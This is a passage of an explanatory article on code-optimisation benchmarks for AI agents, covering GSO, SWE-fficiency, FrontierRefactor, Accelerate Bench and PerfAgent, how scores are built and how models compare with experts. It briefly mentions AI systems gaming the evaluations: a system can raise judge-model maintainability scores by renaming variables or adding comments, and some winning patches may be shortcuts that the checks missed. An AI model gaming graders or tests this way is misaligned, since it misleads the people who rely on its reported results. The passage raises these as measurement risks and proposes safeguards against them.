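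A benchmark can instead keep speedup as its score and set limits on everything else, for example by rejecting any patch that doubles peak memory or slows another workload by more than 10%. This would reject candidate A and keep the ranking simple. However, testing many workloads risks false alarms. If each of 265 workloads had an independent 1% chance of wrongly showing a slowdown, 93% of harmless patches would fail. Rerunning each failed workload and rejecting the patch only if it failed again would reduce this to about 3%. Strict limits would also reject some of FormulaCode's expert patches, while loose ones would let a candidate use extra memory up to the limit without lowering its score.

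Assessing maintainability takes a lot of reviewers' time. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which describes the first version of the benchmark, puts the effort at 40 hours per task, or 6,000 hours for all 150 tasks. That is about three years of full-time work for one person. Once the criteria exist, a model can apply them to any number of candidate solutions.

Reviewers also disagree about readability and maintainability. When Kadam and a second engineer independently rated 383 programs on these qualities, their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Kadam's ratings agreed somewhat better, at 0.74, with a judge model that corrected for the length of the code. But on another benchmark, models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Judge models may also change their scores when someone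 merely renames variables or adds comments, so a system trained on those scores could easily raise them this way.

Kadam therefore recommends keeping, for each quality, at least one measure that the tested system has not optimised for, and having people check a sample of the results. For repository benchmarks, the easiest first steps would be to record peak memory in a separate run and to run a project's own speed tests, where it has them, on each successful candidate. Maintainers could then review a random sample of the fast patches, mixed with the expert's patches and with authors' names removed, to find out how often they would refuse to merge a patch with a good speedup.

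## How do models now compare with human experts?

By mid-2026, the best models, given one attempt per task, matched an expert's patch on roughly half the tasks that allow a direct comparison. A year earlier, no model had done so on even 5% of GSO's tasks. Benchmarks from October and November 2026 cover newer models, but mostly compare the models' solutions with the original code or with one another.

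### Past and current standings

On GSO, where the pass mark is 95% of the expert's speed, the highest score has risen quickly:

| Date | Leading model | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude 4 | under 5% |
| Winter 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% |

The July figure comes from a Stanford collection of benchmark results, which draws on Shetty and colleagues' task reports. Opus 4.7 solved 45 of the 102 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 41, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The collection doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

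The highest SWE-fficiency score in Ma and colleagues' paper is 0.225, for Claude Opus 4.5. That was still the best result among the eight systems that Chen and colleagues compared in April 2026. GPT-5 mini scored only 0.039, although it solves 62.6% of the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks use different scales, but a model can clearly be good at fixing bugs and still do badly on SWE-fficiency.

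SemiAnalysis' results page *MiniMax M3* lists a SWE-fficiency score of 34.8 for M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. If this means a ratio of 0.348, it is well above Opus 4.5's score, but the two aren't comparable because the test setups differed. MiniMax ran the test itself, using Claude Code as the agent software and giving each task one processor core and 2 GB of memory. Ma and colleagues used OpenHands with four virtual processors and 16 GB.

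In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reported results for more recent models on Accelerate Bench, the collection of 32 scientific programs. Given eight hours per program, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cut running time by an average of 67.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 by 59.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol by 49.2%. Opus 5.5's figure counts three runs stopped by its provider's safety system as failures, and without those runs it would be 65.6%. Each Claude model at least doubled the speed of 22 or more programs. The benchmark has no expert solutions, so these results don't show whether a human specialist would have saved more time or less. *Infrathon* (2026) ranks models against one another on 25 tasks in AI infrastructure, and Opus 5.5 had the best result on 17 of them.

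### Results when the workload is hidden

One recent benchmark reports human results, and the models do much worse than the humans. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 60 programs, from short functions to whole repositories. Half the tasks require a faster version in the same language, and half require a rewrite in Rust or Go. The agent sees the code and a description of the behaviour to preserve, but not the workloads that the harness will time. A candidate succeeds if it passes every hidden test and runs faster than the original on every workload by more than the measurement noise, typically about 7%.

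The human solutions succeeded on all 60 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best of six models, succeeded in 40.0% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 34.4% and GPT-6 Astra in 30.6%. The human score is perfect partly because tasks were included only if they allowed a speedup well above the noise.

These rates are lower than the best on GSO, even though a candidate here only has to beat the original code. Most of the failed candidates were correct. Of 1,080 attempts, 774 preserved behaviour, but 208 of those made the program slower and 237 made no measurable difference to its speed. One rewritten image parser took about 30 times as long as the original.

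The hidden workloads probably explain part of the difference from GSO. On a YAML parser, GPT-6 Astra tested its change on an artificial file with 10,000 keys, saw the time fall from 1.54 seconds to about 0.015, and submitted the patch. The benchmark's workloads spent much of their time reading and writing files, which the patch didn't speed up. The measured speedup was 1.146, just short of the 1.157 needed. An agent given those workloads could have found the problem by running them.

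The tasks also differ in how much the agent has to contribute. Translating a program from Python or JavaScript into a compiled language often makes it faster without a better algorithm. Agents succeeded in 43.1% of these translation attempts, but in only 17.8% of attempts where they had to keep the original language.

### What ten systems achieve between them

Chen and colleagues examined patches from ten public submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks on which the expert's patch had met the benchmark's rule in all 12 replays. On 384 tasks (85%), at least one submitted patch matched or beat the expert's, and on 449, at least one beat the baseline.

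On the remaining 66 tasks, the best patch usually came close to the expert's speedup, reaching a median of 85.3% of it on GSO and 87.9% on SWE-fficiency. The gap was large on a few tasks, including nine from SWE-fficiency on which no system reached half the expert's speedup.

The 85% figure overstates what any one system can do, because it uses the best of ten results for each task. If ten systems each matched the expert on a random 17% of tasks, together they would match the expert on about 84%. Real systems individually do better than 17% and tend to solve the same tasks, but taking the best result still raises the score. This also happens with repeated attempts by one model. In *FrontierRefactor*, Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 51.7% of tasks, but succeeded all three times on only 16.7%.

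Someone with a slow program could run ten systems and keep the fastest patch that passes the tests. That would cost roughly ten times as much, and it would work only if the tests rejected broken patches. Picking the fastest patch also favours lucky timings and shortcuts. Chen and colleagues relied on the benchmarks' own checks, so some of the 384 winning patches may be shortcuts those checks missed.

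It may seem odd that systems with scores around 0.2 can solve most of the tasks between them. The SWE-fficiency results show how both can be true:

| Measure on SWE-fficiency | Result |
|---|---|
| Official score of Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 |
| Median speedup ratio of Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.986 |
| Tasks on which Opus 4.5 beat the expert | 212 of 498 (43%) |
| Tasks on which GPT-5.2 beat the expert | 259 of 498 (52%) |
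| Stable tasks on which at least one of ten systems matched the expert | 354 of 411 (86%) |

A few very bad results pull the official score down. The last row is high because it uses the best of ten systems and leaves out tasks with unstable expert results. The middle rows are the best guide to a single attempt by a leading model of early 2026. Its code was about as fast as the expert's on a typical task, and faster on about half of the tasks.

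### How models' patches differ from experts'

When GSO appeared in 2025, Shetty and colleagues examined why models failed on it. In many attempts, the model targeted the wrong bottleneck. In some, it tried to run Python code in parallel, which could not improve speed because Python's global interpreter lock lets only one thread execute Python code at a time. In other cases, a model tried a few changes without success and concluded that NumPy's operations were already optimised.

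Models also avoided low-level code. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 21% of the Python tasks but only 4% of those involving C or C++, apparently with several attempts per task. Working at the wrong level of the software accounted for 25% to 30% of failures. In one task, the slow code was a NumPy routine written in C. The expert wrote new C++ versions of it, while o4-mini left the C code unchanged and added a Python function that intercepted some of the calls.

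About 30% of o4-mini's attempts relied on trivial changes. To speed up blending transparent images in Pillow, for example, it added two compiler flags, although the project already used optimised builds. The expert had written the routine by hand with processor instructions that handle several pixels at once. Such code was risky for the models of the time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried it on another Pillow task, its code accessed memory outside the image and crashed.

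In an update from winter 2025, the GSO team reported that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro explored more, acted sooner and worked in shorter cycles than earlier models, which had often patched symptoms or stuck with their first approach.

Ma and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents on SWE-fficiency choose the wrong file or function about 71% of the time. "Wrong" seems to mean different from the expert's choice. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since there is often more than one way to speed up a workload.

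Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of strategy matters on the 66 tasks that no system had fully solved. They had GPT-5.5 sort each expert patch and each best public patch into broad categories, such as a better algorithm or better use of memory, and checked the labels against the code. The two patches fell into the same category in 32 tasks. In those tasks, the public patches reached a median of 89.8% of the expert's speedup, compared with 81.1% where the categories differed.

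Using the expert's strategy helped only a little. Half of the 32 patches that did so fell below 90% of the expert's speedup, while 11 patches that used a different strategy exceeded it. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often find a useful idea but don't apply it as widely or carefully as the expert did. The strategy categories are broad, however, so two patches labelled "algorithm" may have little in common.

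Agents were more likely to choose the same kind of optimisation as the expert when the expert had improved an algorithm than when the expert had improved the use of memory. The best public patch did so in 21 of 31 algorithm tasks and 3 of 12 memory tasks.

Results for Java are broadly similar. Yi, Gay and Leitner reported in October 2025 that about two-thirds of the models' fixes used the same idea as the developer's.

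### How much depends on the tools?

A benchmark score measures a model together with its agent software, and better software can make as much difference as a newer model. GPT-5.1 solved 21 GSO tasks with OpenHands. With PerfAgent, the system for optimising whole repositories, it solved 45 before any adjustment for shortcuts, the same number that Claude Opus 4.7 solved with OpenHands.

According to *PerfAgent*, the system adds three things to an ordinary agent:

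- **A profile of the workload.** A profiler records which code is running 100 times a second, including compiled code that Python's built-in profiler can't see. A language model condenses the results into a short list of the slowest places.
- **Further attempts.** When the agent submits a patch, the system measures it, profiles the new code and asks for more speed. It allows up to five submissions and keeps the fastest correct one.
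- **Selected tests.** After each submission, the system runs the repository tests that the patch affects and reports any failures to the agent.

In a task to speed up text replacement in NumPy, creating a separate object in C for each array element took 80% of the running time. PerfAgent's first two patches only added faster paths in Python. It then wrote a new routine in C in response to an updated profile, and with its fourth patch the code ran 5.87 times as fast as the original. Across GSO, PerfAgent edited low-level code in 48% of tasks, compared with 31% for OpenHands and 59% for the experts.

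The extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement, because PerfAgent also outperformed the best of five separate attempts by an ordinary agent, at much lower cost. So at least some of GPT-5.1's apparent lack of skill was a lack of information about where the program spent its time. Human experts use profilers too, so this comparison is fairer than one in which the model has to guess.

Timing feedback also helped in a small experiment by Wang and colleagues. On 25 *FrontierRefactor* tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 4 in the first round and on 10 by the third, after seeing how much faster each version ran. Some of this rise may come from the extra attempts. In the main experiment, agents that ran ten or more rounds of measurements succeeded 42.6% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the rest, but this may be because stronger models measure more.

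Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning improves results. In the Stanford collection of GSO results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% in an entry labelled "high", which probably refers to reasoning effort, and 33.3% in an entry without the label. Wang and colleagues found no steady improvement across four effort levels for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. But they used only 25 tasks, so each task counted for four percentage points and a nine-point gain would have been easy to miss.

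Continuing to try new versions can also improve a model's result. MiniMax ran M3 for about 24 hours on a GPU kernel for matrix multiplication. M3 submitted 147 versions, and the best, the 145th, raised the kernel's speed from 7.6% to 71.3% of the GPU's peak calculation rate. Most other models stopped making progress within 30 submissions and ended their runs. MiniMax says an experienced team typically needs one to two weeks to write such a kernel, but it doesn't report the speed of a human-written version on the same test.

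### What "expert level" means here

On GSO and SWE-fficiency, a model performs at expert level on a task if its patch makes the code run about as fast as one developer's past change did. That change may be well short of the best an expert could do. Engineers didn't attempt the tasks under the same limits as the models in either benchmark, so the results don't show whether models or engineers would do better with equal time and tools.

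The models also start with part of the work done. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers usually begin with profiles, traces or dashboards from a running system. They have to decide which slow operation is worth fixing and which measurement matters, and then judge whether a local change will help real users. GSO and SWE-fficiency give the model a slow workload. The model can also infer from being given the task that a worthwhile speedup is possible, which an engineer looking at unfamiliar code doesn't know.

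Accelerate Bench covers more of this work, because the agent can change a program's code, libraries and build settings. These choices can interact. In a program based on QiboTN, which simulates quantum circuits, one change gave a speedup of 1.01 by itself and 6.4 once another change was in place. Changing only the build and run settings of GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, made it run at between 0.29 and 2.12 times its original speed. Yet in 476 runs by five agents on an earlier version of the benchmark, only 40 of the final programs included changes to compiler or build settings.
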